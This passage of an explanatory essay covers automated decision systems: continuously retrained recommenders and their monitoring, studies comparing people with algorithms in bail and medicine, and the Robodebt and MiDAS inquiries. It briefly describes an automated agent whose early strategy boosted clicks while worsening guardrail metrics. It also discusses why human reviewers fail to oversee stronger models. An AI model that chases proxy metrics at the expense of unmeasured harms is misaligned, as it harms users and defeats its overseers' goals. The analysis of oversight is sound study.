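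Results can also change a lot from day to day. *TFNet* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) compared two models in Tencent's app store, both updated every two hours on the same data. The new model's click rate was 3.81% higher on average, but the daily difference ranged from 0.50% to 9.77%. A company that relied on one day's clicks could badly misjudge an update's value.

Yandex Music's recommender has a much faster loop, according to the company's *Sona Technical Report* (2026). The software groups each listener's plays, skips and likes into sessions, waits at least 15 minutes for each session to develop, and sends it to a model that trains continuously. New weights go live every ten minutes. The median delay between an event and the release of a model trained on it is 45 minutes. In an A/B test on smart speakers, the system increased the number of active users by 4.53% and listening time by 6.30%.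 It replaced more than 15 programs for finding songs and the models that ranked the songs, so the test can't show how much the ten-minute updates contributed.

*Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) examines updates every five to ten minutes, but on datasets instead of live users. Adding small updates between full hourly ones raised AUC by 0.13% to 0.24%. Errors from the small updates built up after about 45 minutes, until the next full update removed them. The paper projects that revenue would rise by 1.60% to 4.11%, using conversion rates from studies at other companies. This assumes that a gain in AUC raises revenue as much on one platform as on another, which only a live test could establish.

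### Forecasting something that doesn't react

A forecast doesn't change a hurricane's path, and meteorologists record that path whatever they predicted. Feedback on a five-day forecast is therefore complete and undistorted by the forecast, and it takes only five days to arrive.

In the 2026 season up to 6 September, Google DeepMind's hurricane model predicted storms' paths more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days, according to Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026). Its forecasts of storms' strength were about as accurate as the center's. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the center ranks the model among its best tools, but its forecasters still issue the warnings.

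The decision to warn people is therefore not automated. The model's success also isn't evidence for continuous training, because the comparison with the forecasters doesn't test whether updating the model's weights would help. A weather model can start each forecast from the latest observations while its weights stay the same all season.

Forecasting the number of deaths would be harder, because people board up windows and leave town when they hear a warning.

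### What replaces the reviewer

People can't check every click on an advertising platform before it enters the training data, so engineers put automatic checks at several points in the loop. Each check catches different failures.

The first checks apply to the data. Yandex Music's software removes suspected bots and fraud. It also drops listening that came from experimental models, so that the main model doesn't learn from those models' choices. Iyer and colleagues compare click rates and the amount of data with the previous day's, including within slices of the traffic. Checking slices can reveal losses that the total hides, since a country with 2% of the traffic could lose half its records while the total fell by only 1%.

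Such checks catch missing records and sudden jumps but can miss gradual corruption. If false clicks raised the click rate by 1% a day, it would double in 70 days without failing a test that allowed a daily change of 5%. Bing's engineers also compared each new model with a fixed early version and with one retrained on the latest week. These comparisons are better suited to finding slow damage, unless the data used to judge the models contain the same false clicks.

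A subtler fault arises when the training data don't match the data the model had when it made its prediction. Suppose a user clicks on an advertisement for a tent, and the software includes that click in the history it uses to train the model to predict the same click. The model would do very well in training and badly in use. *Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale* (2026) warns that even a less obvious mismatch between the history used in training and the one used in the live system lowers quality. Yandex Music avoids this by storing the exact cutoff time of the history behind each recommendation, then reconstructing that history for training. This ensures that the model trains on the right inputs, but it doesn't show whether the listener enjoyed a song that played to the end or was even in the room.

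The next safeguard is to try a new model on a small share of traffic. The streaming service Tubi retrains its recommender daily, and *TubiFM* (2026) describes increasing traffic gradually before week-long tests on millions of viewers. A small trial quickly reveals whether a model crashes, responds too slowly or loses a large share of clicks. Small or local harm takes longer to find. With a click rate of 1%, detecting a relative change of 1% takes about 16 million impressions in each group by the usual rule for sample sizes. In the *X-split Argus* test, each group made up 6% of a stream of about 100,000 requests a second. If each request led to one impression, each group would reach 16 million in about 44 minutes. If the change affected only one user in a thousand, finding it would take about a month, and someone would have to know which users to examine.

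A system that releases new weights every ten minutes goes through 1,008 versions in a week. Operators can therefore use a week-long A/B test to approve the training procedure, but not each model it produces. An individual version may get only a brief automatic check before it replaces the last one.

If a bad model gets through, the platform can roll back to an earlier one. Bing's engineers monitored daily results and kept old snapshots for this purpose. Software can also make the switch automatically when clicks or accuracy fall below a set limit. Rollback works best against a sudden failure with a visible effect. It misses a model that slowly gets worse, or one that does harm while clicks rise. It also leaves the bad data in place for the next update.

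Slow effects are easier to find with a holdout, a group of users the company keeps on the old system. *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a two-month test of filters that remove outdated items from a feed. Users with the filters dismissed 0.16% fewer items and had 0.26% (±0.18 points) more positive engagement than users without them. Such small changes would be hard to notice in a before-and-after comparison.

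A holdout can still mislead if the groups affect each other. Suppose an advertiser's budget pays for 100 clicks a day, which two equal groups of users would normally share. A new model that finds likely customers sooner might use 60 of the clicks in its own group and leave 40 for the other. The test would show 50% more clicks for the new model, but giving it to everyone would still produce 100. Ploshkin and colleagues reduce this risk by judging success mainly by a measure of the value advertisers get from the same budget. Changes in one auction affect others, so Ovchinnikov and colleagues measured results across Yandex's whole ad network, even though the new model ran on only part of it.

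None of these checks reveals how an ad would have done if the platform had shown it more often. To find out, the platform has to show some ads at random, much as the bank released a few suspicious payments. This exploration can identify underrated ads, but it reduces clicks and requires a lot of traffic. An ad with a 1% click rate gets about ten clicks in 1,000 impressions, enough for only a rough estimate. A platform with a million ads that replaced a tenth of them daily would need 100 million impressions a day to test every new one this way. In practice, a model has to learn about new ads mostly from their similarity to old ones, and the platform has to reserve exploration for the ads whose predictions are most uncertain. Even unlimited exploration would improve only the estimates of how often people click.

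### More clicks and better outcomes

An A/B test can show that a new model caused more clicks, but not that they benefited anyone. When Yandex tested its new ad model across its partner network, clicks rose by 2.59% and revenue by only 0.43%. Ovchinnikov and colleagues think the extra clicks were useful because their main measure, which tracks what happens after a click, rose by 2.10%. That measure reflects the advertisers' interests, so a purchase the user regretted would still count as a success.

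The choice of measure can change which version looks best. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes software that proposes changes to a shopping platform, tests them on live users and uses the results to choose its next attempt. One early strategy raised clicks the most, by 1.2%, and raised sales by 2.6%, but it worsened every guardrail metric. These metrics track things that a change isn't supposed to damage, which here included viewing time and orders across the whole platform. The agent's fifth strategy raised sales by 4.8% and improved every guardrail metric. This worked because the platform had decided in advance what to protect. If none of the metrics record a harm, nothing steers an automated search like this away from it.

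Engineers running the music experiments at Yandex faced a similar choice when they set how much weight the ranking gave to the chance that a listener would press "like". In an early test, doubling the weight increased the gain in likes from 6.56% to 11.93%. The gain in active users fell from 1.83% to 1.53%, though that difference may be due to chance. Likes are a proxy label, and a system can produce more of them by selecting songs that people tend to like, whether or not those people become more satisfied with the service.

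Asking users directly would help, but few respond. In the study of outdated items, complaints were too rare to show a difference in any single test. The researchers relied more on human raters to judge whether the automatic ranking had improved. Five raters judged each item in a sample, and an item counted as outdated if at least three agreed.

A week-long test also misses effects that take longer to develop. People may click on something because it is new, then tire of it. They may slowly lose trust in a service that keeps showing them lurid headlines, and ranking by engagement can promote harmful material long before anyone stops using the site. Ploshkin and colleagues confirmed their gains with a second test a month later. A repeat test like this can show whether the clicks last, but not how a year of such recommendations affects people, especially if the comparison group used the same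 service for most of that year.

Published results probably make these systems look better than they are. If a company tests 40 useless changes at the usual 5% significance level, about one will appear to be an improvement by chance. Engineers are more likely to write a paper about that one than about the other 39. Some gains are harder to attribute to luck because they are so large, such as the 9.6% increase in revenue that Jiang, Du and colleagues (2026) estimate in *ONELATENT* for a new model at the video platform Kuaishou. But companies have little reason to describe an automatic update that lost money overnight, so readers can't tell from their papers how often that happens.

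## Comparisons of people and algorithms making the same predictions

An A/B test compares two versions of a program, so it can't show whether a person would have done better than either. Researchers began comparing people with formulas in the 1920s, when a formula was a list of points on paper. The results of these comparisons are still the main argument for removing people from the decision.

### From parole tables to Meehl

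*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) begins with a scoring system that the sociologist Ernest Burgess devised while working with the Illinois Parole Board. It gave a man one point for each favourable factor out of 21, such as his age, his type of offence and whether he had held a job. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

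In 1928 Burgess compared his scores with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men. The psychiatrists were right 85% and 80% of the time when they expected a man to keep his parole, and 30% and 51% of the time when they expected him to violate it. Burgess's scores, with a cutoff at ten points, were right 86% of the time when they predicted that a man would keep his parole and 51% of the time when they predicted a violation. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the scores gave a prediction for every man.

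The psychologist Paul Meehl discussed a dozen more studies of this kind in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He limited the comparison to questions with a short list of possible answers, and required that the clinician and the statistical rule use the same data and be judged by their average success. Meehl concluded that the rule would never do worse than clinical judgment under those conditions. He left open-ended questions to clinicians, and thirty years later he still denied wanting to get rid of clinicians.

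Recht reports two later reviews of the evidence. Grove and colleagues (2000) covered mechanical rules (any fixed step-by-step procedure) and treated a difference of less than about five percentage points as a tie. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) covered only statistical rules.

| Review | Predictions | Rule better | About equal | Person better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues | 136 | 46% | 48% | under 6% |
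| Ægisdóttir and colleagues | 48 | 52% | 38% | 10% |

The rules were seldom less accurate than people, but in nearly half of Grove's comparisons the two were about equally accurate. Equal accuracy still favors automation, because adding up points costs less than employing a psychiatrist.

### Why averages favour the formula

Recht argues that the rule wins almost by definition once both sides agree to score predictions by averages. Put everyone with the same recorded data into one group, and let q be the share of the group for whom the outcome occurs. Meehl's conditions require the same prediction p for everyone in the group. If the score is the squared error, the group's average is

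q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

Only the last term depends on the prediction, and it is zero when p = q. The best possible prediction is therefore the group's rate, which is a statistic. If 30% of a group reoffend, predicting 30% for everyone gives an average error of 0.21. A clinician who predicts 10% for some and 50% for others, for reasons unrelated to who reoffends, has an average error of 0.25.

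This explains why a good rule is hard to beat, but it doesn't prove that every rule is good. The calculation uses the rates of the people being scored, but a real rule has to estimate those rates from earlier people. Recht warns that such estimates can be poor when there are too few useful factors or data are missing, and that they go out of date. Medical risk scores may stay unchanged for decades even though they lose their value within years.

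The proof also assumes that the person has nothing to add to the recorded data. Meehl's own counterexample is a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. The table still gives a 90% chance that he will go, but anyone who knew about the broken leg would put the chance near zero.

Meehl accepted that clinicians notice such things, but he wanted to count how often they were right when they said a case was different. He ended his book with the warning that "always the actuary will have the final word". Suppose Glotz has a broken leg on one Friday in 100. His clinician overrides the table on that day and on five others when Glotz looks tired, which makes no difference to his plans. The first override gains one correct forecast. The other five gain 0.5 on average and lose 4.5, so the clinician finishes an average of three forecasts behind the table.

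Recht thinks statistical predictions shouldn't have the final say in decisions. A doctor or judge often weighs benefits that the score doesn't record, and the patient or defendant cares more about their own case than about the average.

### Judges and bail

Bail decisions are well suited to Meehl's comparison of people and algorithms, because a judge has to predict what a defendant will do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and four colleagues trained a model on several hundred thousand cases from New York City. The model combined many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The main outcome it predicted was failure to appear in court, which they call "crime" for short.

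The researchers could observe whether defendants missed a hearing only if a judge had released them, a problem known as selective labels. To address this, they relied on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The model picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judges' 90 to jail, and the researchers compare the remaining 80 with the 80 the strict judges released. All of these defendants were in fact released, so their outcomes are recorded.

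In one simulation, the model reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and racial disparities could fall too. These larger estimates are less certain than the comparison of 80 with 80, because a model that keeps the jailing rate the same must release some people whom judges jailed, and nobody knows for certain what they would have done if released.

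Judges made all the real decisions in New York, so that study couldn't show what happens when a judge and an algorithm work together. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines this in a large mid-Atlantic city, where judges saw two risk scores, each from 1 to 6, and a recommendation to release or detain, which they could override. The city had updated its tool several times, but the study covers only the version used from 2016 to early 2020.

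A judge may override a tool simply because she wants to release more people than its designers did. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's release rate. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had released the 70% with the lowest risk scores.

Angelova and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes for jailed defendants by extending a trend across judges. For example, suppose judges who release 80% of low-score defendants see misconduct among 10% of those released, and judges who release 90% see 11%. The trend then suggests 12% if a judge released them all. Without such a method, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%, because the estimate would have to allow for every possibility from none of the jailed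 defendants committing misconduct to all of them doing so.

With the method, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 15%, and nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm had about as much experience as the rest and similar politics, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

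The stronger and weaker judges used the recorded data in much the same way but used other information differently. The weaker judges became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

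*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports contrary evidence from a randomized trial in which a court gave judges a risk assessment in randomly chosen cases. The recommendations didn't make the judges' decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the risk score or a language model would have made the decisions less accurate. The trial and the New York study tested different algorithms, and a ready-made score may do worse than a model trained on local cases. The result can also depend on the tool's cutoff, a problem Angelova and colleagues avoided by matching release rates.

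The weak results for "AI" in court may partly reflect how few of the tools use advanced machine learning. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, found only one advanced machine-learning system in use for predicting crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Most tools are closer to Burgess's point system. One review they cite reports AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, where 1 is perfect. They describe the comparisons between judges and algorithms as mixed, and conclude that the tools have had at most modest effects on decisions so far.

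*Triage Score* (2026) describes a trial in Utah that randomly assigned recommendations and recorded all the information available to the judges. The trial may provide better evidence because its design should make it easier to compare judges alone, judges with the tool, and the tool alone.

### Combining people with AI

Outside the courts, laboratory experiments have compared people, AI and the two together on the same task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

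They measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores. If test scores typically vary by 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a gap of 5 points. The combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the person or the algorithm did better alone. An organisation that cared only about the measured performance would therefore have done better, on average, to use only the better of the two.

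Which party was stronger mattered a great deal. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One team ran the same experiment on different tasks with these results:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

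Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI. People who can barely tell real reviews from fake ones also can't tell good AI advice from bad. This is a problem for anyone who wants people to supervise a model that outperforms them, because people are least able to judge the model's advice on the tasks where it is strongest.

Combinations of people and AI did worse on decisions, where people chose from a fixed list of options, than on creative work. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. The experiments mostly used the researchers' own platforms and tasks, and the results varied widely, so the averages do not reliably predict results in any one workplace.

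The same team repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find the studies and extract the figures, and by October 2026 had 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the results included the AI working alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence than the first. The agents may also have made mistakes that small human checks missed. Still, the pattern was the same as in the earlier analysis, even though the technology was different and almost none of the studies overlapped.

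In the new data, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, as was having the person and the AI handle separate parts of the work. These are only associations, but they suggest that the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises and a person makes the final decision, may be a poor way to combine them.

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested the effect of giving people the final say over a prediction. They asked 292 people, mostly Swiss students, to use short profiles of American pupils to predict each pupil's percentile on a maths test. Participants chose advice from either a statistical model or another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the advice unchanged, and the other could change it.

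Participants chose the model more often when they could change its advice, 73% of the time rather than 66%. But the forecasts became less accurate, with the average error rising from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. This loss is small, and specialists might have avoided it, since these participants had no expertise and no information that the model lacked.

Participants changed only 60% of the worst quarter of forecasts, which were wrong by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of the others. When they did change one of the worst forecasts, they changed it by less. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the participants failed as an "emergency brake". Even so, most participants thought that a person should almost always monitor algorithms that make important decisions.

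### Accuracy and legitimacy

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that a system may be unfit to make a decision even if it predicts better than people in all these comparisons. They discuss systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person. Their eight consequential examples include the bail tool COMPAS, a child-welfare score in Pennsylvania and the lender Upstart, which said that it had fully automated 73% of its loans. Their definition does not include the other two conditions, automated feedback and retraining.

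They raise seven objections:

1. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to leave college because she is moving to another city, and extra tutoring won't change that.
2. The recorded target is often a proxy label. Courts want to prevent crime, but their data show arrests, which also depend on where police patrol.
3. The training data come from a different population. In some places that use one popular bail tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data behind the tool, so it recommends detaining too many people.
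4. Nobody can predict social outcomes very well. COMPAS had 137 inputs, and a simple model with two did about as well.
5. Errors fall unequally on different groups, and adjusting the algorithm can't remove the causes.
6. People need a way to contest a decision, and providing one uses up much of the saving from automation.
7. People change their behaviour to suit the score.

Better accuracy partly answers the fourth objection but none of the others. The second is harder to overcome, because even a model that predicts arrests perfectly reproduces the choices of the police who made them.

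A minimum driving age is crude, but everyone can understand it and nobody can game it. If a state replaced it with a model that predicted each teenager's risk of an accident, the model might well be more accurate. But families could no longer plan for the day a child will be able to drive, teenagers the model rejected couldn't find out why, and parents would move to neighbourhoods with better scores.

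Wang and colleagues found concrete or partial evidence for all seven objections in each of their eight cases. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to justify them before using them. Their evidence is weaker than it looks because they chose both the cases and the objections, and some of the partial evidence comes from related systems. They also didn't check whether the same objections apply to judges, caseworkers and loan officers.

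That omission matters because the defenders' best reply is to compare these tools with the alternative. Burgess hoped that his point system would make parole more liberal and less political than it was under a board's discretion. If 90% of judges make a tool's recommendations worse when they override it, returning the decision to them also harms people. Wang and colleagues grant that human judgment is noisy, costly, biased and often arbitrary, and that a system may be legitimate if nothing better is available. But they don't accept that a model and an unaided official are the only options. A state could help defendants get to court, set simple eligibility rules, or hold a lottery among qualified applicants when places are scarce.

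The bail researchers tried to address some of these objections. The New York team checked violent crime and racial disparities separately, in case judges cared about more than the outcome the model predicted. Angelova and colleagues chose a setting where the law requires judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and their results were similar for missed hearings, new arrests and different groups of defendants. These choices partly answer the objection that a single target can't capture a judge's goals. The objection about arrests still applies to the results for new arrests, but not to those for missed hearings, which don't depend on where police patrol.

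The two sides also disagree about how common pure prediction tasks are. The umbrella paper said that important ones were easy to find, while Wang and colleagues say in *Against Predictive Optimization* that they found none in which the best action could be chosen without causal knowledge. That seems too strong for predictions about stolen cards or hurricanes, but more plausible for decisions about people's lives, which are their paper's subject. The two sides do have some common ground, and Recht, Wang and her three co-authors later joined Liu and colleagues in their paper on connecting predictions with interventions.

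### What people know that the model doesn't

The results for the most skilled judges in the bail study suggest that people sometimes notice relevant facts that an algorithm misses. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) offers a way to find such cases by sorting them into groups that look alike to every model of a chosen type. Within a group, no such model can do much better than predict the same number for every case. If an expert's opinions still track the outcomes within a group, the expert is adding information that the models don't capture. For example, a doctor may have examined the patient, or may see something in an X-ray that none of the models detect.

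Suppose the best available models give 100 patients a 30% chance of a collapsed lung and can't separate them further. A doctor suspects 50 of them, of whom 25 have the condition, while only 5 of the other 50 do. Using the doctor's opinion, the forecasts become 50% and 10%, and the average squared error falls from 0.21 to 0.17. Alur and colleagues prove that, for a perfectly sorted group, the improvement is at least

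4 × (covariance between the expert's opinion and the outcome)².

Here the covariance is 0.1, so the guaranteed improvement is 0.04, which equals the actual improvement. In the experiments, people did worse than the algorithm on average. But on one X-ray task, their judgment could improve the algorithm's predictions for nearly 30% of patients, and the method could identify those patients in advance.

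Shah, Mandal and Azhar reply in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (November 2026) that better predictions aren't enough to justify a reviewer, because an opinion has practical value only if it changes what someone does. They prove that the value of consulting a person equals the average loss from sticking with the model's choice after hearing that person's opinion.

Suppose that, among the 100 patients, treating a healthy one does 1 unit of harm and missing a sick one does 4. Treatment is then worthwhile above a risk of 20%. Using the model alone, the hospital would treat everyone, including 70 healthy patients, for a total harm of 70. With the doctor's opinion, it treats only the 50 suspected cases. It treats 25 healthy patients and misses 5 sick ones, for a total harm of 45, which is 25 less. If missing a sick patient instead does 19 units of harm, the threshold falls to 5%. Even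 the patients the doctor doesn't suspect have a 10% risk, so the hospital treats everyone regardless of her opinion. Consulting her then doesn't reduce the harm, although she knows just as much as before.

Shah and colleagues studied five radiologists reading 500 chest X-rays for five conditions. With a threshold of 1/2, a radiologist's opinion tended to have the most decision value in the cases where it most improved the prediction. The correlation averaged 0.48 across the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. With a threshold of 5/6, only 7 of the combinations had any decision value. Among the cases where model and radiologist disagreed most, an average of 97% had none. The researchers judged each radiologist against the majority of the other four, which may make the radiologists look better than they are, since they can share the same mistakes.

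The reply weakens the case for having a person review everything, but it doesn't refute Alur and colleagues. It gives organisations a better way to choose cases for human review, which is to select those where the reviewer might plausibly move the estimated risk across the threshold. For example, if a bank blocks payments with an estimated risk above 4.8%, an analyst is more likely to change the decision on a payment at 6% than on one at 60%.

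### Why a nominal reviewer may not help

People can misuse advice in opposite ways. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) distinguishes algorithm aversion, in which people discount a program after seeing it make a mistake, from automation bias, in which they defer to it and miss errors they had the information to catch. An organisation that adds a reviewer for safety is mostly exposed to automation bias. In two experiments reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants with help from what they believed was an AI system. When the advice was wrong, their judgments shifted towards it, particularly if they saw it before making up their own minds.

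Deference to a tool can be deliberate. Bail judges who release someone against a tool's advice may have to answer for it if that person commits a crime. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without recommendations and found that lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation, apart from any information it contains, changes the consequences of a decision for the judge.

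Public scrutiny changes how often judges follow an algorithm's advice without making them better at using it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely just before the vote to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon went back to following the advice about as often as before.

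Rare errors make the reviewer's job difficult even without bias. Suppose a system makes 10 mistakes in 10,000 decisions. A careful reviewer catches 8 of them and wrongly objects to 1% of the correct decisions, which is about 100. If the organisation acts on every objection, its errors rise from 10 to 102. The reviewer is still worth having if each mistake caught would have done more than 12.5 times as much harm as a correct decision wrongly reversed. That may well be true of a fatal drug dose. But when 93% of objections are wrong, the reviewer will probably stop raising them and the organisation will probably stop acting on them.

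Recht warns that people who constantly defer to software lose expertise, and that the drudgery of following mechanical rules makes them complacent. A radiologist who spends years confirming a model's readings gets less practice at reading X-rays unaided, and will need that skill most when the model fails. The argument is persuasive, but the experiments here don't test it. Most last a single session, and Vaccaro and colleagues say their 2026 results don't establish how working with AI affects skills over time.

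Adding a reviewer can therefore satisfy a legal requirement without making the system safer. A reviewer is more likely to help if she forms an opinion before seeing the model's prediction, has information that the model lacks, and sees only the cases where her opinion could change the decision. Someone also has to measure whether her overrides improve decisions, as Meehl wanted. Few organisations seem to do this, and the bail study suggests that many would find the overrides less useful than they had hoped.

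### Fixed models and ordinary days

In nearly all of these studies, the experimenters chose a model, froze it, and compared its average score with people's on ordinary cases, often old ones. Supervisors are most needed for systems that retrain on the results of their own decisions, where their main job is to notice when a new version has gone wrong. None of these studies shows how well people do that, or how much worse outcomes are without them.

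Averages are also poor at revealing rare catastrophes. If a test of 3,000 cases contains none, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a system that makes a million decisions a year would cause about 1,000 catastrophes. A person might do no better, but the test can't show whether that is true.

The bail studies would also be hard to repeat in a court that used an algorithm to decide whom to release. They depended on judges disagreeing about whom to release, and an algorithm with a single cutoff would remove that variation unless the court released some high-risk defendants at random.

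## Official inquiries into automated benefit and debt decisions

An official inquiry usually starts with a catastrophe, which tests on ordinary cases rarely include. Inquiries can also demand documents that an agency would never publish voluntarily. Auditors, judges and parliamentary committees have reconstructed how four government programmes looked for overpaid benefits in Australia, Michigan, the Netherlands and the UK. All four used software to pick out people to investigate. They differed in how much the software decided after that, and only the Dutch programme used a model that learned from past cases.

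### Robodebt and the averaged income

Australia's Department of Human Services used a scheme popularly known as Robodebt to recover welfare overpayments. Software compared the earnings employers had reported to the tax office with the earnings people had declared when claiming benefits. The law based entitlement on a person's actual income in each fortnight, but an employer's report gave only a total for a longer period, often the whole tax year. The software therefore divided the total equally among the fortnights in that period, a method called income averaging.

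Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in half a year, at A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. They correctly declare no income while claiming, so they owe nothing. But the software averages their income over the whole year, to A$1,000 a fortnight. To keep the rates simple, say the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150. The software then calculates an overpayment of A$425 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,525 in total, and a 10% penalty raises the debt to about A$6,080.

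Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits don't. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the official inquiry, points out in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that averaging suits students especially badly, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

The department had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. According to the Royal Commission's *Report* (2023), the department used to treat a mismatch as a reason to open a file. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the person and, if that didn't explain the mismatch, asked the employer for details. They used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement.

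Under Robodebt, the department planned to examine 866,857 mismatches from three tax years with as little staff work as possible. After the full launch in September 2016, it sent 20,000 notices a week, equal to the number of files it used to review in a year. People now had to disprove the tax office's figure themselves, sometimes for jobs they had held five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

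Anyone who didn't reply got an averaged debt. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people had made contact, so the department could have expected this to happen to most people. Many notices went to old addresses, and the department had deliberately left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Some people logged on and confirmed the annual figure, which was correct, without being warned that the software would then average it. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

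By then, newspapers were reporting on families who received debt notices at Christmas and on a young man's suicide. The department kept basing debts on averaging alone for almost three more years. It stopped in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that an average couldn't prove a debt without other evidence. In 2020 the government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts totalling A$1.751 billion. *Accountability and justice*, a 2022 report in which an Australian Senate committee called for the inquiry, gives a higher figure of about 433,000 people with wrongful debts, because it includes those who had paid nothing. The government also settled a class action for A$112 million in 2020 and agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million.

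### MiDAS and the unanswered questionnaire

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find fraud in October 2013. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a federal court described how the system worked. The software compared claims with employers' reports and flagged any mismatch. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, applied fixed if-then rules to the answers, issued a finding of fraud, and began collecting the money from tax refunds and wages. Staff could do any of these steps except generating the questionnaire, but the software could also do them all by itself, usually making its findings at night.

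MiDAS also averaged income. If an employer reported only a quarterly total, the software spread it evenly over the 13 weeks. For example, a worker might earn $650 a week for four weeks, lose the job and claim benefits for the other nine. The software would turn the $2,600 total into $200 a week, so the worker would appear to have hidden $200 in each of the nine weeks.

Michigan law defines fraud as an intentional misrepresentation, and the software had no way to assess intention. It counted a claimant as having lied deliberately if they didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post. It also treated claimants who replied as guilty of fraud if they ticked "I needed the money" as their reason for believing they were entitled to benefits, even if they had just denied giving false information on purpose.

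The penalty was four times the overpayment when the overpayment was $500 or more. The agency told one plaintiff to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty because she hadn't answered a questionnaire in her online account. It withdrew the fraud finding in 2017.

Staff had made these decisions before. A consulting firm on the project recommended automating them, partly to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud". After automation, the agency made many more findings of fraud, but reviewers overturned most of them.

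The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after 22 months. A first review covered 22,427 of the computer's decisions and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). This is the source of the 93% error rate that people often quote for MiDAS. The complete review is described in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

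| How the agency had decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

That comes to about 44,000 reversals, or 70%. The agency said that in most of these cases people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to deceive anyone. The reviewers also reversed every finding that relied only on a missing reply, whatever the claimant had done.

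The agency didn't assign cases to investigators at random, so the apparent halving of the error rate in the table may reflect stronger cases rather than the investigators' work. Investigators also repeated one of the software's mistakes, which was to average wages over a quarter. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published partway through the review of the cases with staff involvement, reported that 72% of the reversals so far involved this averaging.

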